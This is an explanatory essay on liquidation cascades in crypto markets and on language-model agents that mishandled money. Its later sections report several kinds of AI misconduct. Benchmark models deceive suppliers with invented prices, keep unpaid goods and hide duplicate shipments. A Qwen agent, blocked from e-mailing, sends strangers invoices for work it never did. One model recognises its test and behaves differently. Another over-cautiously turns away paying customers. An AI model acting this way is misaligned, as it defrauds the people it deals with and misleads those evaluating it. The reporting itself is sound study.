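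When the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging (ADL). It picks a trader on the winning side and closes that trader's position against the bankrupt one. Here it would close 10 bitcoin of the trader's short position at $45,000, although the market price is $44,000, so the trader would lose $10,000 of profit. Basis Desk's *What Is Auto-Deleveraging (ADL) on Crypto Exchanges?* (2026) explains that exchanges usually rank traders by profit multiplied by leverage, so those with high profits and high leverage go first.

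The loser could not have paid the winners in full anyway, so this is less unfair to them than it may seem. Unlike selling in the open market, ADL sends no order to the order book, so it has no direct price impact and can stop a liquidation cascade. But it can still lead to selling, because many short positions are hedges rather than bets on a fall. A market maker may own 10 bitcoin and hold a short position of the same size to protect itself from price moves. If ADL closes the short, the firm is left with 10 bitcoin in a falling market and will probably sell them.

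DeFi lenders rely on outside liquidators, who receive collateral at a discount, because a smart contract cannot start a transaction by itself. If a borrower owes $1,000 against $1,200 of collateral, a liquidator might repay $500 and receive $540 of collateral, a bonus of 8%. This makes the loan safer, because $660 of collateral now backs $500 of debt. But if the collateral had already fallen to $1,050, the same liquidation would leave $510 for $500 of debt, making the loan less safe. A larger bonus makes it more likely that someone will act during a panic, but they have to act sooner, while there is still enough collateral for liquidation to make the loan safer.

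Decentralised futures exchanges combine the two designs. According to Basis Desk's *How Perp DEXs Handle Insolvent Positions & Vaults* (2026), independent keepers close the positions and receive part of the trader's remaining collateral. If a liquidation comes too late on a DeFi lending platform, the loss falls on a reserve, the lenders or, as after MakerDAO's failed auctions, holders of the platform's own token.

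### Terra, May 2022

Terra collapsed because of an exchange rule, although the rule did not force anyone to sell. Its stablecoin, TerraUSD, relied on this rule rather than a store of dollars to hold its value. The Terra blockchain's software let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, Terra's other token, or a dollar's worth of Luna for one new TerraUSD. The software destroyed the tokens people handed in.

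In calm conditions this kept the price steady. If TerraUSD slipped to $0.98, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. These purchases pushed TerraUSD back toward a dollar. At $1.02, traders did the reverse. The feedback stabilised the price as long as somebody would buy the new Luna at close to its current price.

But under the rule, holders received a fixed dollar value in Luna, a token whose price changed. Exchanging 100 million TerraUSD creates 1 million Luna when Luna is worth $100, and 100 million when it is worth $1. Suppose 10 million Luna exist, worth $1 billion in total, and TerraUSD holders leave in batches of $100 million. Suppose also that every dollar they take out by selling new Luna lowers the total value of all Luna by a dollar.

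| Batches so far | Luna created by the latest batch | Luna in existence | Total value | Price of one Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 million | $1,000 million | $100.00 |
| 1 | 1.0 million | 11 million | $900 million | $81.82 |
| 5 | 2.6 million | 18.3 million | $500 million | $27.27 |
| 8 | 9.2 million | 36.7 million | $200 million | $5.45 |
| 9 | 18.3 million | 55 million | $100 million | $1.82 |
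| 10 | 55 million | 110 million | $0 | $0.00 |

The tenth batch doubles the number of Luna and leaves them all worthless. If there are more than a billion TerraUSD, the people holding the excess get nothing. Anyone who understands this will want to get out before the others, and anyone who owns Luna will want to sell before the new tokens arrive. The real collapse was therefore faster than the one in the table.

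At the start of May 2022 there were about 18 billion TerraUSD, most on deposit with Anchor, a lender on Terra's blockchain that paid nearly 20% interest a year. TerraUSD slipped below a dollar on 7 May, and two days later the total value of Luna was less than that of TerraUSD. Luna fell from about $80 to a fraction of a cent in about a week, while the number of Luna tokens rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion. A foundation that supported Terra spent nearly all of its 80,000 bitcoin trying to defend TerraUSD's price.

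The software limited how much TerraUSD people could exchange for Luna each day. On 11 May Terra's founder, Do Kwon, backed a proposal to raise that limit from about $293 million to about $1.2 billion. He wanted to let holders exit TerraUSD faster, but this also meant creating Luna faster.

In *Anatomy of a Run: The Terra Luna Crash* (2023), Jiageng Liu, Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar studied blockchain records and estimated that the crash wiped out $50 billion in market value. They found that a single attacker was unlikely to have caused it. A few large holders reduced their positions on 7 May 2022, and others, who could see this on the public ledger, did the same. Wealthier investors left first and lost much less than poorer ones.

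Investors also had false evidence that the rule worked under stress. TerraUSD had fallen below a dollar in May 2021 and recovered, and Kwon credited the software. When he pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025, he admitted that a trading firm had secretly bought TerraUSD to restore the price. A New York judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that December.

### The crash of 10 October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. American stock exchanges had already closed, so crypto was one of the few markets where people could react immediately. Bitcoin fell from around $122,000 earlier that day to below $105,000, and some smaller tokens briefly lost more than half their value. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, the highest total on record, affecting more than 1.6 million traders.

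Such totals measure the size of the positions, not what their owners lost. A trader with 10x leverage whose $10,000 position is liquidated loses about $1,000. CoinGlass also warned that the true total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest crypto exchange, published at most one liquidation per second.

Several exchanges resorted to ADL. On Hyperliquid, a decentralised futures exchange with public records, ADL closed about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, according to Tarun Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025), the first formal study of the method. Chitra calculated that Hyperliquid took far more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses. A speculator whose short position closed near the bottom may not have minded much, but a firm using its short as a hedge was left exposed to further price falls.

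Binance also mispriced some of the margin that traders posted. It accepted USDe, a token that the company Ethena designed to stay worth one dollar, as margin for other trades, and valued it by the price on Binance's own order book. That price fell to about $0.65, while USDe stayed close to a dollar on the main DeFi exchanges. A trader with $10,000 of USDe as margin was then credited with only $6,500, and could face liquidation even if the position itself had lost no more money. Soon afterwards, Binance paid about $283 million in compensation to users who had borrowed against USDe or two other mispriced tokens. Compound had made much the same pricing mistake with Dai in 2020.

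Binance blamed the crash on the tariff news, high leverage and thin liquidity. It said the wider market hit its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, while USDe fell sharply only after 21:36. Star Xu, founder of the rival exchange OKX, blamed Binance for promoting USDe with high yields, which encouraged customers to borrow against it and buy more. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly replied that USDe could not have caused the crash because the market had hit its low before USDe fell.

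Neither man is neutral, since Xu runs a competitor and Dragonfly had invested in Ethena. But public price data supports Binance on the main point, because it shows that the mispricing came too late to start the crash. The mispricing did cause avoidable liquidations afterwards, which is presumably why Binance paid. It is harder to tell why so many buyers disappeared in the first half hour. Binance admitted that parts of its system had slowed down, and ADL may have driven some market makers away. No regulator appears to have published a reconstruction of this crash like the one for May 2010.

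### The cryptography scare of December 2026

The next big crash began with a warning about cryptography, the mathematics meant to ensure that only the holder of a private key can spend a coin. On Wednesday 2 December 2026, three American government bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), also told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken them.

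Bitcoin peaked at $61,243 on 1 December and closed at $58,857 on the day of the warning. On Thursday 3 December it fell almost 14%, to its lowest level since August 2024, and then recovered to about $52,800, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). EconoTimes' *Leveraged Crypto Liquidations Reach $2.64 Billion in 24 Hours* (2026) counted 309,494 liquidated traders by that afternoon. Long positions made up roughly 83% to 85% of the value liquidated.

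The steepest fall came on Friday 4 December, when bitcoin lost about 10% in 30 minutes at around 5:30 p.m. New York time (Berkowitz, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, 2026). It fell from near $47,500 to below $42,000 in that half hour, according to CoinDesk figures (cited in Amyot, *Markets*, 2026). Exchanges liquidated more than $2 billion of long positions within an hour (Faisal, *Bitcoin Plunges Below $42,000*, 2026). Hyperliquid alone liquidated $646.7 million in one hour that evening, a third of its total for the week (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Liquidations Reach $646.7 Million in One-Hour Reading*, 2026).

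Crypto exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion in the 24 hours to 05:30 UTC on Saturday 5 December, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026). Faisal puts the total slightly higher, at $3.9 billion. The October 2025 total was about five times as large, but by Berkowitz's figures the whole crypto market was worth about two and a half times as much then.

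Reports also differ on how far bitcoin fell. Berkowitz's chart, which ends early on 5 December, shows a low of $43,303, 29% below the 1 December peak. *Was Bitcoin's Crash Driven More by Leverage Than Direct Selling?* (Daodu, 2026) gives a low of about $40,811 later that day, 33% below the peak.

Some of the pressure to sell came from ordinary loans, where borrowers have longer to respond than on a futures exchange. Trump Media, the US president's media company, borrowed $200 million against bitcoin on 30 November, according to Amyot. The loan started at 74% of the collateral's value, so a 26% fall in that value was enough to leave it uncovered. The company reportedly transferred $25 million to meet a demand from its lender. Another lender, Maple Finance, said borrowers across the industry were getting such demands, according to Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Falls Below $42,000* (2026). The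 same newsletter reported that Metaplanet, a Japanese company that holds bitcoin, had said it might sell about 15% of its coins but had not decided.

### How much of the fall did the news justify?

The fear had some basis, because OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their unreleased models had found the cryptographic weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both companies planned to replace their encryption by mid-2027 but saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not publish their methods, so investors could not tell whether the flaws affected bitcoin. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that security experts interviewed on 3 December had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

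Investors had other reasons to sell. Most of the experts who spoke to ABC News for *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) blamed the security alerts, but Deutsche Bank also pointed to expected rises in American interest rates. Technology shares fell sharply on the same Friday.

Timing can help separate news from forced selling. Friday's half-hour plunge came two days after the government's warning and a day before the AI companies' statement. No comparable announcement seems to have come out in between, although someone on social media claimed a breakthrough at a laboratory, which one of its scientists denied. About half of Friday's liquidations happened within one hour. A liquidation cascade probably explains much of Friday's plunge. It explains Thursday's fall much less well, because investors were still working out what the warning meant.

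Analysts also compared sales of futures with sales of actual coins, known as spot sales. They counted "taker" orders, in which a trader accepts the best price on offer to trade immediately. Daodu reports that the trading firm DWF Labs found $10.2 billion more taker selling than taker buying in bitcoin perpetual futures, but a difference of only $113 million in the spot market. A second pair of figures shows the same pattern, with $8.3 billion in futures and $349 million in spot since Thursday morning. Daodu credits the second pair to the exchange Bitfinex and Amyot credits it to CoinGlass, so several outlets have probably repeated one set of data.

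Daodu rightly rejects the popular view that these ratios prove leverage caused the crash. Taker selling includes liquidations, but it also includes orders from worried owners who keep their coins and sell futures as protection. The amounts also suggest that much of the selling was voluntary. The two 24-hour liquidation totals, for Thursday and for Friday night, add up to about $6.4 billion for all cryptocurrencies, less than the $8.3 billion of net selling in bitcoin futures alone. Exchanges may have underreported liquidations, but they would have to have missed many for forced sales to account for all the selling.

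Coin owners may also have sold more than the spot figures suggest. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day*, reports $9 billion of "realized losses" over two days. Analysts calculate these losses by comparing a coin's price when it moves on the blockchain with its price when it last moved. But this counts transfers to a safer wallet as well as sales, and many people might make such transfers during a security scare.

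A third method is to wait and see how much of the fall reverses, as most of the quantitative funds' losses did in August 2007. For comparison, in an earlier crash on 21 November 2026, bitcoin dropped to $55,106 overnight, and exchanges liquidated $2.7 billion of crypto positions in 24 hours. Duprey (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes Below $56,000 as $2.7 Billion Crypto Liquidation Wipes Out Traders*, found no confirmed trigger from outside the crypto market, but investors had withdrawn money from bitcoin funds for three sessions in a row.

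| | November crash | December crash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price | about $61,770 (a day before the later price) | $58,857 (close on 2 December) |
| Lowest price | $55,106 | $40,811 |
| Later price | $60,135 (the same day, 14:39 UTC) | $47,398 (7 December) |
| Share of the fall recovered | 76% | 37% |
| Remaining fall | 2.6% | 19.5% |

By this measure, forced selling and other temporary pressure caused about three quarters of the November fall but just over a third of the December one. In the loop gain formula, the December figures correspond to a g of about 0.37.

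I put little weight on the exact number. Starting from the peak on 1 December lowers the recovered share to 32%, and prices had different lengths of time to recover after the two crashes. The rebound may also partly reflect relief that OpenAI and Anthropic saw no immediate threat. But if borrowers were still selling coins to repay loans on 7 December, some of the remaining 19.5% was temporary too.

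Researchers can better estimate the effect of forced selling when they can identify the sellers. In *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets* (2007), Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford studied mutual funds that had to sell American shares because their customers were withdrawing money. These withdrawals usually had little to do with the companies whose shares the funds sold, so a price fall that later reversed was probably due to the selling. Hyperliquid's public records would allow a similar study of liquidations on that exchange, but researchers would still have to estimate what everyone else would have done without the liquidations.

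Even if we could measure forced selling perfectly, we would not know whether the rest of the fall was reasonable. Suppose bitcoin would become worthless if somebody broke its cryptography, and nothing else had changed. A lasting fall of 19.5% would mean investors had raised their estimate of the probability of a break by almost 20 percentage points. This seems high for a threat that officials called neither immediate nor widespread, though higher interest rates could account for part of the fall.

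Later news made the fear seem more reasonable. White reported that on 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports that blockchain's development, warned people to treat BN254 as insecure. BN254 is a mathematical curve that several privacy tools rely on. The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were unaffected, and bitcoin uses a different curve. Bitcoin closed at $46,391 that day, higher than the day before, which fits the idea that forced selling had pushed the price too low and had since run out.

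Nine Bitcoin developers have made new cryptography their top priority and aim to publish proposals by the end of January 2027. Tyler Winklevoss, co-founder of the exchange Gemini, told his followers that the price would rebound quickly once the developers convinced investors that they could make the change. He has an obvious interest in a rebound, but his prediction is a useful test of how much fear about cryptography contributed to the lasting fall. If a convincing plan appears and the price barely moves, that fear probably contributed less than most of the experts thought.

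## Language-model agents that mishandled money

A fixed program that mishandles a case will do so the same way every time, but LLM agents are less predictable. They can handle many situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a customer asking an office shop for Dutch chocolate milk. But they can also lose track of what they own, accept a false claim, or respond differently when the same case recurs.

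Conventional trading software usually keeps its balances and orders in a database, whereas an LLM agent works mostly from its context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once, and may lose any fact that drops out of it. Conventional software also accepts only certain kinds of input, while an LLM agent may read messages from strangers alongside its owner's instructions, and the model receives both as text.

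An agent that makes occasional mistakes can pass even a long series of tests. Suppose an agent pays the wrong amount in 1% of cases. It still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If it then makes 1,000 payments a day, about ten of them will be wrong.

### Lobstar Wilde's gift

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of cryptocurrency, a social media account and tools for trading tokens. Unlike the AI that worked on Moonwell's oracle code, this agent held money itself. According to SolanaFloor, Pash concentrated on giving the agent desires and autonomy, and advised other developers against telling agents what not to do.

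Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR at a time and sending it to people who begged for money online. One asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding of about 52 million tokens.

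In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traced the mistake to a crash earlier that day. The agent had produced a tool name longer than its model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected the whole conversation and Pash had to start a new session. The agent's saved files survived, including descriptions of its personality and tools, but the size of its LOBSTAR holding was recorded only in the old conversation. Before shortening a long conversation, the software normally prompts the model to save important facts, but a crash skips that step.

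Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. The agent picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth for the new gift, checked its balance only after the purchase, and treated the whole balance as what it had just bought.

Other explanations fit the facts less well. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an automatically written entry, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request, but the agent bought roughly the right amount. Some observers suspected a misplaced decimal point, but that error would be unlikely to produce exactly the agent's whole balance. Pash's account explains both amounts, though only he has seen the agent's full records.

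He joked that a character limit had cost him $450,000. But the crash only triggered the failure, as the server that Knight Capital's technician missed had done. The agent sent roughly a thousand times as many tokens as it had bought, and nothing compared the two numbers. Checking the balance before and after the purchase would have exposed the error, and a spending cap outside the model would have applied even if the agent had skipped that check.

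News outlets valued the same tokens at about $250,000 or about $441,000. The crypto news site ForkLog gave the lower figure, which matches the agent's post mentioning "a quarter million dollars". COIN360 attributed the higher figure to blockchain data and reported that LOBSTAR rose from $0.0038 to $0.011 as the story spread. At those prices, 52.4 million tokens would be worth between $199,000 and $576,000.

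Probably no one could have sold all the tokens for either amount. The recipient sold part of the gift for only about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Pash didn't lose his original $50,000. The wallet earned a fee on every LOBSTAR trade, the mistake attracted traders, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000.

### Anthropic's shopkeeper

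In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon's staff restocked it and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items, but it lost money.

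Claudius lost the most money on tungsten cubes, which became a craze among the staff. It quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

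Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. A shop that gives everyone 25% off must set prices a third above cost to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. A fixed pricing program, though unable to find the chocolate milk, would not have given discounts in response to customers' pleas.

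Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a more successful second phase, with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and extra shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it could collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but Anthropic considered such procedures among the most effective changes.

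Adding an AI "CEO" to supervise Claudius helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the CEO tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the CEO shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Its employees had also begun to tire of haggling with Claudius, which alone would have improved profits.

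The newer models still accepted false claims. During a vote on a name for the AI CEO, one employee said, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius believed him and ended up declaring another employee the actual head of the business. Both agents also agreed to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

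Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. According to Futurism, an agent in the newsroom started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The reporters had also talked it into giving away its stock.

### Newer models in a simulated shop

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a third phase, but Andon Labs has kept testing newer models in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the first version of the lab's test in February 2025, reported that the best models made a profit in most runs. Yet every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant "meltdown" loops. These breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so a bigger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

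The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the average bank balance at the end of several runs. These are some of the results from autumn 2026:

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model for one simulated year |
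|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

Claudius's mistakes in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Andon Labs found that the top models worked through the whole year without getting worse. Among Grok models, the average rose from $35 for Grok 4.3 to over $10,000 for Grok 4.7. Small differences in the table mean little, however. Andon's margin for GPT-6 Astra is about $1,070 either way, which is more than the gap between that model and Gemini 4 Carbon.

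A simulation can also mislead the model. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed small orders, missed wholesale prices, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon considered this caution only part of the reason for its low score.

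The more capable models have also begun to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

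The instructions resemble a rule that states the wrong goal. They tell the model that Andon will judge it "solely" on its bank balance, which it can raise by misleading a supplier. But a high score doesn't require cheating, since Andon reported that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

### Real customers

Agents have done much worse running real businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with human baristas and a manager called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that Mona had arranged permits, electricity and staff. But by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made only $5,700 in sales.

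Some of that was the normal cost of opening a café, but Mona had also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona lost track of past orders once they dropped out of its context window. Lobstar Wilde similarly lost track of its tokens when a reset wiped the only record of them.

The café was still unprofitable in November. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

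Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, tested whether newer models could start a business themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five real companies, with $1,000 per company and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 companies lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
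| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses don't include the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent very little. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon attributed more to pessimism than to data (新智元, *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利*, 2026). It also read a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026).

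Fable sold much more but spent too much to attract customers. One of its companies, which sold same-day funeral programs, took in $338 from two orders and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. Faisal also reported that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, Fable's five companies together would have taken in about $1,640, still slightly less than the roughly $1,710 they spent.

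This is weak evidence about the models' business sense, because many new companies run by people would also lose money in their first three days, and Andon had no human competitors for comparison. The results do show that a good score in a simulated shop doesn't guarantee a profit from real customers.

In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* described giving seven agents $300 each and telling them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many e-mails that its providers blocked it, so it started sending invoices instead. The agents billed strangers a total of $12,431, almost all of it for work the Qwen agent claimed but hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices.

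Like Mona, these agents cost more to run than they earned. Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 on the models and $360 on the agents' purchases. A cap on purchases would have limited only the smaller cost and would not have stopped the invoices.

### Trading contests

In autumn 2025 the research company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks with the same instructions and market data. Four of the six lost money. The winners' profits in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, from the crypto news site Protos, match the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other models' losses differ, perhaps because the two outlets recorded the accounts at different times.

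| Model | Profit or loss (Protos) | Profit or loss (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 | +$2,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +$489 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | −$4,201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | −$4,555 |
| Grok | −$4,531 | −$5,792 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | −$5,874 |

Fees account for part of the losses. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, about a quarter of what it lost, while Claude made only 38 trades. Nof1 said trading costs had dominated the results in early runs. But Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, and still won.

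All six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades. To profit overall, a trader who wins 30% of the time needs an average gain more than 2.3 times the average loss, and one who wins 25% of the time needs more than three times.

The ranking could easily be due to luck. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek was up 120% after nine days, with a balance of $22,031. It then lost more than half of that balance and finished up 5%. If the contest had ended on the ninth day, DeepSeek would have won and looked highly skilled.

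Qwen's 22% gain was not far above what luck alone might have produced, by a rough calculation. Suppose each account moves at random, typically by 10% a day. That figure is a guess, but DeepSeek's account swung at least that much. The typical spread over 14 days would be about 10% × √14, or 37 percentage points. The best of six such accounts should finish about 1.27 times that spread, or 47 points, above the average. The average account lost 30% by ForkLog's figures, so the luckiest of six unskilled traders could expect to gain about 17%.

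The University of Hong Kong ran a longer live test in which at least eight models traded for six weeks. Qwen again came first, with a gain of nearly 10%, but DeepSeek fell from second place in Alpha Arena to last, with a loss of 15.1%. Models that traded more did not necessarily earn more. Qwen's second win is mild evidence of skill, since a model picked at random from eight would come first one time in eight.

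## Do many AI traders amplify shocks or dampen them?

A trading contest tests how well one agent manages its own account, but it reveals little about a market in which thousands of agents trade. Central bankers have worried about such markets for much of 2026. In June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In a November speech, her colleague Jonathan Hall said that agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A few days later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of herd-like behavior that could disrupt markets (Reuters, 2026, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

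The warning depends on four claims:

- Many agents will use the same few models and read the same news.
- Agents that share a model will make the same trades.
- Their orders will arrive faster than other traders can absorb them.
- The pauses that exchanges already use will not stop the fall.

If any one of these is false, the danger is much smaller. The evidence for them is uneven and comes almost entirely from simulations.

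### How much do agents share?

Barr was referring to traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Wang and Saxena found this pattern in published research. Of the 15 academic trading agents they reviewed, 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family and 14 read news. They add that hobbyists who build their own agents tend to rely on the same few free data sources.

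Academic designs are a poor guide to what customers run, though. Robinhood and Binance let customers bring any model, and neither company appears to have published how many customers use each one.

Agents also have to hold the same share before their agreement can move its price. Robinhood's customers had about $250 million in agentic accounts in October. If a tenth of that were in one of the largest American companies and every agent sold at once, the sale would equal at most a few minutes of normal trading in its shares. Selling $25 million of a small company's stock at once could push its price down a lot. So the first claim is plausible, but for now it matters mainly for thinly traded shares.

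### Do agents with the same model act alike?

The evidence that they do is fairly strong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a model made mistakes on the same forecasting questions. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, averaged 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth:

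N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.5. The figure ranged from 1.2 for Mistral models to 1.6 for Llama models. Some of this correlation probably comes from the questions, since a surprising outcome would fool independent human forecasters too.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in how far the price was from the asset's value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' views. After removing the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, they compared what was left. The more capable two models were on general tests, the more similar their remaining trading patterns were. Whether the models came from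 the same company made no significant difference.

If each remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. Ross and colleagues put the second at about half the variance of a single model, so that much would remain even in a very large and varied group of agents.

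This result deserves some caution because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could greatly affect the trend across pairs. The remainders also include sensible reactions to the trend and the analysts, and two good traders who read the same analyst would probably agree.

### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested the warning most directly. They first measured how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded a single position. In each prompt, they told the model that it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, and gave it recent prices and the profit or loss so far. In half of the prompts, they added one unsourced report that American regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

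DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale was of all or nearly all of the shares. Without the report, the models behaved less alike. Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its position was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new.

The models also sold in response to real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Given the same text, all three models sold their whole position in every trial. DeepSeek and Gemini also nearly always sold in response to the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna almost always kept its shares in those two cases, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation.

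Gemini's answers to the AP tweet suggest that a model can seem to use judgment when it is recalling its training data. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often recognised the hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Models could not recall a new hoax, because it would not be in their training data.

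The measurements show that many agents would sell everything at about the same time. Selling on such news is not obviously foolish, though, and the study has no human traders for comparison. The Emulex hoax fooled people long before language models existed.

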